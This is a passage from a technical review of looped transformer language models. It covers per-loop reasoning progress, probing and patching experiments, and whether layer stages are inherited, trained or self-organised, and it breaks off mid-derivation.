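Stopping after one loop is an unfair test for Huginn, which usually ran far more loops in training. Ouro is a fairer test because its training also covers loop 1. Ouro loses two-thirds of its accuracy when it stops after loop 1, even though in a full run that loop already gives the same token as the last loop at more than 80% of positions.

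These figures don't show how much each later loop contributes. Chen and colleagues give some evidence from their own model, which they trained further on solutions it had written with four loops. After this training, it scored 48.5% with one loop, 59.1% with two and 62.7% with four. The second loop provided about three-quarters of the gain, which supports a milder version of the view, in which each extra loop helps less than the one before.

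They also tested which loops benefited from the further training. Using the updated block only in loop 1 left four-loop accuracy almost unchanged (56.3%, against 56.2% originally). Using it only in loops 2 to 4 raised accuracy to 62.5%, nearly as high as using it in all four loops. The improvement therefore depended on what the later loops computed, even though most tokens no longer changed in them.

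Later loops may do still more when a task requires several facts in sequence. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that when a looped model tracked an object through a story, its answer improved gradually over the loops, and a linear probe could read the object's final location more easily with each loop.

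## How far each loop advances on tasks with known steps

Nobody knows what a language model should have worked out halfway through continuing ordinary text, so researchers also train looped models on artificial tasks whose intermediate results are known. If the task is to follow links from A to B to C to D, they can look for B, C and D after every virtual layer. If B becomes readable in loop 1, C in loop 2 and D in loop 3, each loop is probably taking one step. If all three become readable together near the end, the loops divide the work in some other way. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses graph connectivity, the task of deciding which points in a network are connected by a path, because it relates the number of loops to how far information has to spread.

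### What theory allows

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that other researchers cite to support the idea that one loop equals one reasoning step. If an ordinary transformer writes m tokens of reasoning before it answers, a looped transformer with a few more layers and wider vectors can reach the same result in m loops without writing anything. The looped transformer receives m blank tokens after the prompt, and a counter in its state marks which blank to fill. Each loop fills the next blank with what the ordinary transformer would have written at that step.

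The theorem shows that one step per loop is possible, but not that training produces it or that loops can't go faster. Saunshi and colleagues also studied a task in which the model jumps backwards through a sequence of letters, with each jump depending on the last. They prove that a one-layer block can make p jumps in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, which is 7 loops for 32 jumps. In their experiments, one layer looped six times answered 99.5% of 32-jump questions correctly, compared with 49.0% for a single layer run once. A three-layer block reached 99.5% in two loops, an average of 16 jumps per loop unless it found a shortcut.

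A loop can cover many steps by joining partial results. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, gives a construction for deciding whether one point in a network is reachable from another. Each loop joins the paths found so far end to end, so their maximum length doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a network of 33 points, the longest route needed could have 32 links, and the construction needs at most six loops, while following one link per loop could take 32. Both rates are possible in theory, so only experiments can show which one training produces.

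### Following links around a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues gave their models the 16 links of a cycle in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops H from 1 to 15. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, the answer for four hops from node 3 is 9. Training scored only the final output, so nothing directly rewarded the models for representing 11, 6 or 2 along the way.

One experiment compared a four-layer block looped eight times with an unlooped stack of 32 layers. Both apply 32 layers in sequence, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the unlooped one has 25.7 million. Each model was trained five times from different random starting points, and a run counted as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops. The result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights.

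| Learning rate | 4 layers looped 8 times | 32 unlooped layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Looping therefore isn't necessary for solving the task, but the looped model learned it over a wider range of learning rates. A 16-layer block looped twice also has 32 virtual layers, but it failed in all five runs at the highest learning rate, so having enough virtual layers didn't guarantee success.

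A cycle of 16 nodes offers a shortcut, because 12 hops forwards lead to the same node as 4 hops backwards. In the one run where Sesodia and colleagues checked this, a looped model still went through all twelve forward nodes in order. They also tried a cycle of 32 nodes, where going backwards is never shorter for the distances they tested. On this cycle, the unlooped model never got past one hop in three runs. One looped run reached six hops, but the other two reached zero and one, so only one run shows an advantage on longer chains.

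### A staircase and a late burst

Both models can solve the task at a learning rate of 0.0003, so we can compare how they do it. The table shows the first virtual layer at which linear probes could decode each node in a four-hop question, for one run of each model. The last row comes from an unlooped model that Sesodia and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.001 with extra scoring of its intermediate layers.

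| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Unlooped | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Unlooped, intermediate layers scored | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, a new node becomes readable roughly every four virtual layers, or once per loop. In the unlooped model, no node is readable for the first 25 layers, and then all four appear between layers 26 and 30. In two other successful unlooped runs, most of the nodes also appeared late, although in one the first node appeared at layer 17.

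The unlooped model may have started combining links well before layer 26. The probes read only the position just before the answer, and the model could have combined links at other positions and moved the results there at the end. The late burst shows when the nodes reach that position, which may be after the model works them out.

The extra scoring in the last row applied to predictions of the usual next token after layers 8, 16 and 24, not to predictions of intermediate nodes. Two of the five runs solved the task, and this earlier scoring was enough to produce a staircase in both. A staircase can therefore form without shared weights, which suggests that it depends on which layers are scored during training as well as on the architecture.

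The number of loops also affects the pace. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block looped 16 times advanced about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. The four-layer block looped eight times took about two loops to complete the first hop and caught up later by completing two hops in one loop. An eight-layer block looped four times completed several hops per loop. In the third run of the 16-loop model, probes could never read hops 2 to 7, yet the model answered 99% of the questions correctly, so a looped model can solve the task without a hop-by-hop progression that probes can detect.

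### What the patching test can establish

In their activation patching test, Sesodia and colleagues paired prompts that had the same links but different starting nodes. They copied the states at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit from one prompt to the other. On six-hop questions, copying after loop 2 switched every answer to the source prompt's answer in two of three runs. In the third run, copying after loop 6 did so.

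The copied states clearly determine the answer, but they could hold the current node, the starting node or the final answer, since any of these would produce the same switch. A harder version of the test used two prompts with different links. If the state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the new prompt's links. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases. The state might instead record where in the prompt to look next, which would be useless once the links were listed in a different order.

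### Differences other than looping

The two models differ in more than weight sharing. Only the looped model receives a learned vector before each loop that identifies the loop number. Its attention and MLP output weights also start at zero, unlike the other model's, so each layer leaves the stream unchanged before training.

The loop vectors don't explain the staircase. When Sesodia and colleagues trained the looped model without them, three of four runs still solved the task, and the hops still became readable in order. The starting weights are a more serious problem for the comparison of success rates. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) had introduced the zero start to keep training stable in its own looped models. Greater stability helps a model tolerate a high learning rate, so the starting weights may partly explain the 5-to-0 result at 0.001. A fairer test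 would give the unlooped model the same zero start.

### The training budget sets the pace

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used group word problems to measure the pace of looped models more precisely in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* One such problem is like tracking four cards through a list of shuffles and giving the total rearrangement after each one. The 24 possible rearrangements of four cards form a group known as S₄. Because training scores an answer at every position, each intermediate result has a known correct value.

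In successful models, the correct answers spread from left to right. After each loop, Zhang and colleagues counted how many positions from the start of the list were right, and they called the edge of this solved region the frontier. It moved at a nearly constant speed, which matched the speed that training required:

positions solved per loop ≈ length of training lists / loops used in training

A model trained with 8 loops on lists of 32 shuffles has to solve 32/8 = 4 positions per loop to finish, while one trained with 32 loops has to solve only one per loop. The table gives the median speeds for small models on S₄.

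| Training loops for a list of 32 | Speed needed | Speed measured |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 |

Models with more loops than they needed advanced more slowly, spreading the work across all the available loops. Retraining could also change the speed. Zhang and colleagues took models that solved one position per loop on a harder group, A₅, and retrained them with fewer loops. In all four runs, the speed rose to two positions per loop.

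The rule has limits. On A₅, a group with 60 elements, models that needed a speed of 4 reached only about 2.5. On parity, where the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5, however many loops were available. Parity steps are so simple that attention can probably combine more than one of them without extra computation. Many runs also failed to learn a frontier at all, including 14 of the 22 runs on A₅ that started from scratch.

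Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the frontier reflects real computation by corrupting the state at one position in one loop and letting the model finish. The damage spread only to later positions, and it didn't affect those the frontier had already passed. The boundary between unaffected and affected positions moved at the measured speed.

### From parallel to serial solutions

A model could solve group word problems much faster than by working through the list one shuffle at a time. Two neighbouring shuffles can be combined into one without knowing what came before them, so a model could combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 32 shuffles would take five rounds instead of 32 steps.

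Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary transformers learn such parallel solutions, while weight sharing switches training to a serial one. Some of their looped models were trained with eight loops on lists of 32, enough for the parallel method. These models still learned a frontier that moved about two positions per loop, and they often ran out of loops. Their average accuracy was 69% after eight loops and 97% after sixteen, because the extra loops let the frontier reach the late positions. By 48 loops, accuracy had fallen to 78%. Adding position information that would have helped the parallel method didn't change the outcome.

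This is good evidence that looped models tend to learn serial solutions. The evidence that weight sharing causes the switch is weaker, because the finding about ordinary transformers comes mainly from earlier research. Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons, at a depth of 12 virtual layers, show differences in accuracy rather than in method. On lists twice as long as those in training, the fully shared model scored 21% on S₄, compared with 15% for an unshared model with the same number of parameters and 26% for an unshared model of the same width, which had about ten times as many parameters.

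### Uneven steps in graph walks

The number of loops used in training doesn't always determine so exactly how many steps each loop advances. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang trained a two-layer block on walks of up to eight hops on a ten-node network. Some models had eight loops and others six. During training, they scored only the answer after the last loop. They then applied the output step after every loop to see which node the model would have named.

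Under the training-budget rule, the eight-loop models would move one hop per loop on an eight-hop walk, and five of the twelve did. Two others moved two hops per loop, reached the answer by loop 5 and stayed there, and another mixed steps of one and two hops. With six loops, about 1.3 hops per loop would have been enough, but three of the five six-loop models moved two hops per loop and then stayed at the answer.

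The difference may come from the tasks, since the models in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* had to give an answer at every position, while the graph-walk models gave only one. Some of the irregularity may also come from the measurement, because the output step was trained only on states from the last loop. In one model, the predicted node barely moved for several loops and then jumped seven places.

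### Steering a frozen block

Differences in pace raise the question of whether one block can take steps of different sizes. Wu and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained block and changing only the state that entered it. If F is the block and h is the state after loop t, the next state is

h′ = F(J(h))

where J is a small learned linear map with 25,088 parameters. It changes each token's vector separately, so it can't bring information from one token to another. Any link-following that requires this has to happen inside the frozen block.

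In one experiment, a six-loop model that had just finished an eight-hop walk ran one more loop. Without a map to change the state entering that loop, the model moved to the next node in 48.2% of cases. With a map trained for one hop, it did so in 99.6%. A different map made the same block move two hops in 98.2% of cases. How far a block advances therefore depends on the incoming state as well as on its weights. This supports the view that the same weights can do different work in different loops, although here the researchers, not the model, produced the change in state.

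The control didn't last. When they applied the one-hop map before every loop, accuracy fell as follows.

| Extra loops with the one-hop map | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct node | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |

With ten nodes, the last figure is no better than guessing. Each map was trained for a single extra loop, and a steered loop probably produces a state slightly different from those the map was trained on. These differences would build up with each use.

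The maps also worked better when they matched a step the model had already learned. In three six-loop models that moved two hops at a time without steering, applying the two-hop map twice succeeded in 85–98% of cases, while applying the one-hop map twice succeeded in only 18–23%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the training. Models trained to output the next node after every loop reached 100% with a one-hop map but 13.2% with a two-hop map. Models trained only on the final answer averaged 66.5% with the one-hop map and 50.5% with the two-hop map. The maps seem to select among steps the block has already learned in training.

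### Attention carries the choice of step

To find out how the incoming state selects a step, Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention weights between a one-hop run and a two-hop run of the same network, leaving the content available to that layer unchanged. In three models chosen because they used both step sizes, copying two-hop attention into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The choice of step therefore depends in large part on which positions the second layer's heads attend to, though the copied attention didn't always switch the answer.

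They repeated the experiment in Ouro 2.6B with short stories in which ten people pass a letter around. They first fine-tuned the model to follow one to four passes in its four loops, then froze it and trained a map on questions with up to eight passes. On 256 eight-pass questions, the frozen model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying the attention of sixteen heads in loop 4 from runs with the map into runs without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying attention from loop 2, or from other heads in the same layers, gave no correct answers.

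By loop 4, the steered run had probably worked out which sentence contained the answer, and the copied attention pointed to that sentence, so this result doesn't mean that the unsteered model followed eight passes once its attention was corrected. Another test supports this reading. When attention was copied between two stories that had the same path up to the final pass, the model usually gave the name at the attended place in the receiving story (182 of 256 cases). The sixteen heads seem to collect the result of a search that happens mostly in earlier layers and loops.

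### Steps across loops, labour within them

In these small models, successive loops can carry out successive steps of an algorithm. The layer-by-layer evidence suggests that the layers inside a loop also play different roles in each step. In the group word problems, Zhang and colleagues corrupted separate parts of a two-layer block. Nearly all the damage to other positions came through the first layer's attention. The second layer's attention had less than about a tenth of the effect, and both MLPs fell in between. The first layer therefore brings in most of the information a step needs, and the rest of the block presumably processes it.

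Individual layers have distinct roles in a step in each of these models, but the position and order of those roles can differ between models. In the two-layer graph-walk models, the second layer's attention chose the next node. In Ouro, the sixteen heads were in the 42nd, 44th and 48th of its 48 layers.

A loop does not always correspond to one step. In the cycle task, the eight-layer block made several hops per loop when it ran for four loops, so successive steps also occurred across the layers within a loop. With two layers and sixteen loops, most of the same sequence occurred across loops. Whether stages appear within or across loops on the same task can therefore depend on how the virtual layers are divided into loops.

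The attention profiles that Blayney and colleagues measured may not show progress from one link to the next, because a layer can fetch a different link in every loop and still have the same mixing score.

Measurements from late loops are also poor evidence that a model didn't work through a sequence of steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a model reaches a fixed point, skipping a loop makes no difference, whatever happened earlier. They trained 64 models on two simple tasks. In all 50 that solved enough test examples, skipping a single loop preserved every correct answer, even though the models differed greatly in how well they handled longer inputs. Those differences came from the loops before the state settled.

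### When the facts are in the weights

The tasks so far put all the links in the prompt. Language models often have to combine facts they learned in training, such as who performed a song and who that person married. Kohli and colleagues studied this with invented facts. In an ordinary transformer, early layers may find the first fact, but the second lookup happens in later layers, which may not store the second fact. A looped model can use the same stored facts again in the next loop.

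One test used pairs of facts never combined during training. An unlooped eight-layer model could find the intermediate answer but not the final one, while a four-layer block looped twice learned to find both. But *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a two-loop model whose accuracy on unfamiliar combinations remained far from perfect because of how it represented the intermediate answer. Changing that representation without retraining made accuracy nearly perfect. Loops can carry out successive steps only if each one leaves its result in a form the next can use.

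Models also needed fewer loops than steps to follow longer chains of stored facts. Kohli and colleagues found that models trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 facts, and models trained with seven or eight learned chains of up to 16. Running the six-loop model for more loops let it handle chains of up to 17, but too many loops made the correct answers less certain.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, traced the intermediate answers in these models and found that they became readable in order. The six-loop model first reached 80% accuracy on six-step chains at loop 4 and on twelve-step chains at loop 6, so doubling the number of steps added only two loops. Replacing the part of the state that represented an intermediate answer changed both the later intermediate answers and the final one. However,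 when the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same intermediate answer by another route, the model still gave the original final answer in over 99.5% of cases. The later steps in this setting therefore build on the stored intermediate answer, which the patching tests on the cycle task couldn't establish.

But gradual progress across loops can also come from a single step spread over several loops. Massoli and colleagues also trained models to recall single facts, such as a person's birthplace, which requires only one lookup. When training scored only the final loop, the fact became readable gradually, and models with eight loops took nearly twice as many loops to recall it as models with four. When training scored every loop, most of the information was readable after loop 1. The models had spread out the lookup because scoring only the final loop didn't favor finishing sooner.

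### How far this carries over to language models

The models that show clear staircases are small, with at most about 26 million parameters in the cycle and group tasks. They train on a single kind of problem, in which every step is necessary and has one correct result. Most tokens in ordinary text don't require a chain of steps, which is one reason Ouro settles so many of them in its first loop. Ouro's training also scores every loop, and the results on single facts suggest that this encourages the model to finish whatever it can in one pass.

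Huginn is a counterexample, since Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in it. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the number of loops varied during training, so the model had no fixed number to adapt to. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models that Massoli and colleagues examined was also trained with a varying number of loops, and its intermediate answers still appeared in order. However, that model's training data consisted entirely of chains of facts, which may matter more than the number of loops.

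*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) reports the most direct test in a pretrained language model. Mu and Wang gave Ouro, with no further training, short scenes with lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and asked what colour was in Bob's box. Loop 1's output was already correct for at least 95% of the questions that needed only one of these facts, but for far fewer of those that needed both.

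| Model | Both facts needed, loop 1 | Both facts needed, loop 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 58.3% | 93.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 65.3% | 99.5% |

Guessing among four possible colours would give 25%, so a single pass through Ouro's block can often take two steps. Later loops mostly help when the first pass fails. To see what they add, Mu and Wang took the attention queries from loop 3, which determine which tokens each head attends to, and put them into loop 1 at the same layers and heads. This corrected 90% of the relevant errors in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one, while queries from other questions corrected about as many as guessing would. In the corrected cases, the heads in loop 1 could already fetch the right colour but had the wrong queries.

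Some of the transplanted queries seemed to carry the intermediate answer. When they came from a scene in which Bob had a different box, the model chose that box's colour in 45% and 48% of cases, more often than any other colour. In Ouro 2.6B, another 35% of choices followed the position of a line in the prompt. The colour choices are what we would expect if the same heads repeat a lookup with new information in a later loop. The effect was much weaker on natural questions than in these simple scenes, with the transplant correcting fewer errors in Ouro 2.6B and giving no benefit in Ouro 1.4B.

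## Whether stages are inherited, induced by training or self-organised

A looped model could have early, middle and late stages in each loop for several reasons. It may inherit them from an unlooped model that supplied its layers. Its training may reward every loop for acting like a complete model. Or the stages may self-organise during training, without being specifically encouraged, because they are a useful way to arrange a stack of layers. Blayney and colleagues lean towards self-organisation, writing that the division into stages "may not purely be a training artifact".

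### What "learned or architectural" means

Researchers sometimes call a pattern architectural when it is also learned. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggested an architectural mechanism for the shift into compression in Pythia 410M because it always occurs at layer 5. But the model learns this shift over about its first 1,000 training steps.

It helps to ask three separate questions, each of which needs its own comparison.

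| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which stages does the design permit? | Change the design and keep the training the same |
| What does the design produce before training? | Measure a model with random weights |
| Which of the permitted patterns does training select? | Change the training and keep the design the same |

Massoli and colleagues made two of these comparisons in their study of when stored facts become readable. They first compared designs by training looped and unlooped models of equal effective depth on the same invented biographies. The looped models reached half of their final readable information at 23–65% of their depth, depending on how many facts they had to store, while unlooped models of the same width reached it at 81–88%. They then kept the looped design and scored every loop during training, which made nearly all the information readable after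 loop 1. Both design and training affected the timing, so even this one measurement cannot be attributed to either alone.

A design can also rule out a repeated sequence of stages. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that run each layer twice before moving to the next, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Such a model goes through its stack only once, so it can't repeat a whole early-to-late sequence. In a 6-billion-parameter model, this order scored slightly worse on benchmarks than looping the whole stack (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and better after that.

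Gao and colleagues argue that looping a whole stack forces one set of weights to do different jobs. If a 48-layer stack runs twice, its third layer runs at depths 3 and 51, where an unlooped model's layers might do very different work. This assumes that the stages stretch across both loops. If the second loop repeats the stages from the start, the third layer does early-stage work both times and the conflict is smaller. Gao and colleagues compared benchmark scores rather than stages, so their result doesn't show which happened.

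### Stages that came with the weights

Retrofitted models show that stages can survive looped training, but they are the weakest evidence that looped models develop stages themselves. The retrofitted versions of Llama, OLMo-2 and TinyLlama all began with pretrained layers, and each kept the attention profile of its own source model. If looped training had imposed the stages, we might expect the three profiles to become more alike. Blayney and colleagues also found similar patterns in versions retrofitted with fewer loops.

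Starting from pretrained layers doesn't determine how a model divides its work among loops. LoopUS and the retrofitted OLMo-2 both began as ordinary language models, but Olszowiec and colleagues found that LoopUS settled only 33% of its answer tokens in loop 1, while the retrofitted OLMo-2 was among the models that settled 76–89%. The two models differ in design, training and source model, any of which could explain the gap.

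Ouro 2.6B inherits its stages from Ouro 1.4B, which had already been trained with loops. Its makers duplicated the smaller model's layers to form a 48-layer block, and each half of the block has its own Llama-like attention profile. A normal four-loop run therefore goes through the full sequence of attention stages eight times.

Ouro 2.6B does not have a single early-to-late sequence stretched over its 48 layers, so a recurrent block does not always organise itself into one. Further training could have produced a single sequence, because the two halves of the block have separate weights. The number of attention cycles seems to depend on how the makers built the block, not on where a loop begins and ends. A 48-layer Ouro trained from scratch would confirm this if it had only one cycle per loop. The inheritance may be limited to attention, since Wang and Reid found only one band of nameable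 content in each loop of Ouro 2.6B.

Copying layers during training can leave a lasting pattern even in a model that never loops. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained a 24-layer model by starting with four layers and repeatedly copying layers in the middle. The copies began with identical weights and then trained separately. In the finished model, the size of attention's contribution to the residual stream rose and fell every four layers. Two looped models with four-layer blocks, trained from scratch, had the same cycle.

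The copies had plenty of time to diverge. On Kapl and colleagues' schedule, the model trained at its full depth for about 49,000 steps and then for a final phase of 30,000 more. The cycle persisted throughout, which makes it more plausible that Ouro 2.6B's doubled profile is also left over from duplication. However, Kapl and colleagues measured how much attention adds to the stream, not how evenly it spreads. Their cycle shows that layers have different roles within a block, but not that these roles follow the order of stages in an ordinary model.

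### Training that could make each loop a complete model

Ouro 1.4B and Parcae have no unlooped ancestor, so inheritance can't explain their stages, but their training might. Ouro's loss covers the prediction at the end of every loop, which directly rewards each loop for doing what a complete model does. Parcae's training draws the number of loops at random and sometimes runs only one, which makes the model an unlooped transformer in those cases.

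Blayney and colleagues say that such cases make up a minimal fraction of Parcae's training. If the number of loops follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8, the probability of exactly k loops is

P(k) = e⁻⁸ × 8ᵏ / k!

Parcae trains with one loop about 0.3% of the time and with four or fewer about 10% of the time, so single-loop training puts only slight pressure on the model. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* trains with an equal chance of every loop count up to a maximum, so with a maximum of eight, one loop would come up 12.5% of the time.

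Random loop counts could still matter in another way. When the count varies, many different loops can be the last, and the coda must be able to use the state from each. This encourages the block to end every loop with a state in a similar form, even if the model almost never runs just one loop. But random counts don't guarantee stages like those of an unlooped model. Huginn was also trained from scratch with random counts, and its attention profile matches no known unlooped model, probably because of its normalisation.

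Massoli and colleagues tested random loop counts more directly, in models that combine stored facts. A released model trained with random counts reached its answers in fewer loops than one trained with a fixed count of six, but it had also trained on longer chains, of up to 22 facts instead of 13. When they retrained both kinds of model on chains of up to 13 facts, most of the difference disappeared. The model trained with random counts then needed at most one loop fewer on chains of two to six facts, and up to one loop more on chains of 11 to 13. The test measured progress across loops rather than stages within them, but it shows that a difference in training data can look like an effect of the loop schedule.

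### Small models without these pressures

To remove both kinds of pressure, Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models from random weights and never ran them as unlooped transformers. The models always ran four loops during training, and the loss covered only the prediction made from the final state, so the objective did not reward the first three loops for producing a usable prediction.

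Blayney and colleagues trained looped models with recurrent blocks of 4, 8 or 12 layers, testing three versions of each length, and compared them with a 12-layer unlooped model trained in the same way. The looped models had token vectors of width 512 and four attention heads per layer, and were trained on 3.7 billion tokens.

| Version | Distinct layers, for blocks of 4, 8 and 12 | Resemblance to the unlooped model |
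|---|---|---|
| Two prelude and two coda layers | 8, 12, 16 | Closest overall |
| Two prelude and two coda layers, with input injection | 8, 12, 16 | Closer in the last loop, worse in earlier loops |
| No prelude or coda | 4, 8, 12 | Less close |

Models with a prelude and coda but no injection developed distinct mixing stages that repeated in each loop and resembled those of the unlooped model. This is the best evidence for self-organisation, because it shows that repeated stages don't require pretrained layers, a loss on every loop or a random number of loops.

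The runs use less than a two-hundredth of the 800 billion tokens used for Huginn. This small amount of training may matter less for whether stages appear at all. Pythia's compression stage appears after roughly 2 billion tokens, at about 2 million tokens per training step. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports something similar in an unlooped 8-billion-parameter model. The number of dimensions the token vectors effectively occupy rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle-to-deep layers and falls near the output, and this pattern is already visible at an early checkpoint.

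The ranking of the three versions is less certain, because a longer training run could change which one most resembles the unlooped model. The ranking of Gao and colleagues' two layer orders reversed only after 1.2 trillion tokens, more than 300 times as many as Blayney and colleagues used here.

Blayney and colleagues also judged these profiles largely by eye, without the correlations they calculated for the large models. That makes it hard to tell how much of the match comes from layers that loop. With a four-layer block, half of the layers in the profile are prelude or coda layers, which run only once. The models without a prelude or coda match less well, as we would expect if the run-once layers provide part of the resemblance. Among the closely matching models, the one with a 12-layer block is the most informative, because 12 of its 16 layers loop.

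### Why input injection favours the last loop

The result with input injection doesn't fit the idea that every loop repeats the stages equally well. The weights and the injected input are the same in all four loops, so the differences must come from the state. These models always stop after loop 4, so only the state from that loop reaches the coda. Because the prompt is injected again in every loop, loop 4 can process it afresh, which leaves the earlier loops freer to do something else.

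Retrofitted Llama and Parcae also have input injection, but their profiles resemble those of unlooped models even in the early loops. This may be because they were trained with random loop counts, so the coda had to work with the output of many different loops. If so, stages can develop without special training, and random loop counts help them appear in every loop.

This is only a guess, because the large models also differ from the small ones in size, data and, for Llama, starting weights. Researchers could test it by retraining the small models with injection and a random number of loops, then checking whether the early loops come to resemble the last one. This would take little compute, since each of the original runs took less than 12 hours on a single H100 GPU.

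### Token-like input and prediction-like output

A block might have early and late stages for a simpler reason. In a model without a prelude or coda, the block's first layer receives token embeddings in loop 1, and its last layer must produce a prediction in the final loop. Every loop uses the same weights, so each one begins with layers suited to reading tokens and ends with layers suited to making predictions. On this account, the middle loops repeat both stages because they have no other layers to use, whether or not those stages help.

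Applying the loss only to the final loop doesn't remove this pressure. The last layers must still learn to produce a prediction in loop 4, and the same layers also run in loops 1 to 3. The small experiments show that the stages can repeat without a loss on every loop, but they don't show that repeating them is useful.

Ouro 1.4B fits this explanation because its early layers move the state back out of next-token form in loops 2 to 4. But the model is also trained with a loss on every loop, which could cause the same behaviour. It would be better to look for this conversion in the small models without a prelude or coda.

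Kapl and colleagues' layer-swapping experiments also offer some support. They compared two looped models with an effective depth of 24. One ran a four-layer block six times, and the other ran a four-layer block four times, with four separate layers before the loop and four after it. Swapping middle layers did much more damage to the fully looped model, while the other was about as robust as an ordinary transformer. This would be expected if looped layers become more interchangeable once other layers handle the input and output. But the more robust model also had 12 distinct layers instead of four, which could be enough to explain the difference.

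If a model needs to do its early and late processing only once, looping just the middle layers should be more efficient. Ekbote and colleagues found that this did make better use of limited training compute. For a fixed number of parameters, though, looping the whole stack usually gave the best predictions, so repeating the outer layers has some benefit.

The explanation is weaker for blocks that sit between a prelude and a coda, since these blocks neither receive raw tokens nor produce the final prediction. If it is right, their looped layers should have less distinct early and late stages than those of a standalone block. Blayney and colleagues trained small models of both kinds, so comparing their looped layers alone would test this. The explanation also doesn't account for why the middle layers of a language model mix less information between tokens, or why a linear probe finds answers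 most easily there.

### What an untrained model would show

None of these experiments shows what stage profile a looped model has before training. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights, using five random starting points for each design, but measured only whether the state settled, not how attention varied between layers.

Weight sharing alone can make each layer's attention repeat from loop to loop, so comparing against an untrained model would test whether the shape of the repeated profile depends on training.

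An untrained model probably has a nearly flat mixing profile. Its random weights are usually small, so most attention scores are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly. Every layer would then have a mixing score near 1.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports this kind of test for TabPFN-3, an unlooped transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In the trained model, the effective number of dimensions in the internal states rises with depth and then falls. Randomising the weights of the 24 main blocks, while keeping the trained input and output parts, gave a flat profile on every dataset, so the architecture alone didn't produce the pattern. The same test on a looped language model would need no training, and any remaining resemblance to an unlooped model would have to come from the architecture.

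### When stages form during training

Measuring a looped model's stage profile throughout training would show whether its stages form before or after it starts to benefit from extra loops. No study from 2026 appears to have done this, and the closest example is still Chiang and colleagues' 2020 study of ALBERT during training.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) tracks a related quantity, the number of times each layer repeats. Each layer in these models can vary how often it runs, and training adds no penalty for extra repetitions. Later layers came to repeat more than early ones. The increase began only after the model had learned to predict text reasonably well, at a validation loss of about 3.27 in all configurations. The paper gives a wide spread of 0.59 around that figure. If the loss is in nats, this range corresponds to a perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible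 next tokens) of 15 to 47.

Kohli and colleagues' *Loop, Think, & Generalize* also follows looped models through training, but it measures their accuracy. One model took a long time to learn to combine up to four stored facts, then extended this to 19 facts in relatively few additional training steps. It may have spent the long first phase learning an operation that the block could reuse, so that longer chains mostly required repeating it. Accuracy alone can't show whether the layers within the block had already divided up that operation.

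Measuring attention profiles at successive checkpoints could help distinguish these possibilities. If the stages form as early as they do in an unlooped model, before extra loops improve predictions, a stack of layers probably learns them first and looping merely repeats them. If they form only once extra loops improve predictions, looping may help create them.

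## How normalisation, input injection and loop stability shape the stages

A model can repeat its stages only if its layers receive similar states in every loop, which depends on how the design carries the state from one loop to the next. A separate design choice, where to normalise the residual stream, affects what the repeated pattern looks like. Huginn's state settles, but its attention lacks the usual stages, which Ouro's attention roughly has even though its state keeps drifting.

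### A fixed point for each layer

Suppose a block of k layers has reached a fixed point X, so that running all the layers returns the same state:

Bₖ(… B₂(B₁(X)) …) = X

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

B₁(Bₖ(… B₂(Y) …)) = Y

The left side is now a complete loop that starts at layer 2 and ends at layer 1. It maps Y to itself, so Y is a fixed point of that loop. The same step works for every later layer. Blayney and colleagues show that the proof also holds with input injection.

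The state at the end of each loop can converge even though the layers within the loop keep changing it. For example, in a two-layer block, the first layer might halve its input and the second might add 3. Starting from 0, the state at the end of each loop is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it approaches 6. At 6, the first layer halves the state to 3 and the second brings it back to 6.

Attention settles along with the state. A head scores pairs of tokens with the product X M Xᵀ/√d, where X holds the inputs to attention, M combines the head's query and key weights, and d is the head's width. If the inputs change by Δ between loops t − 1 and t, the scores change by

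(Δ M X(t)ᵀ + X(t−1) M Δᵀ)/√d

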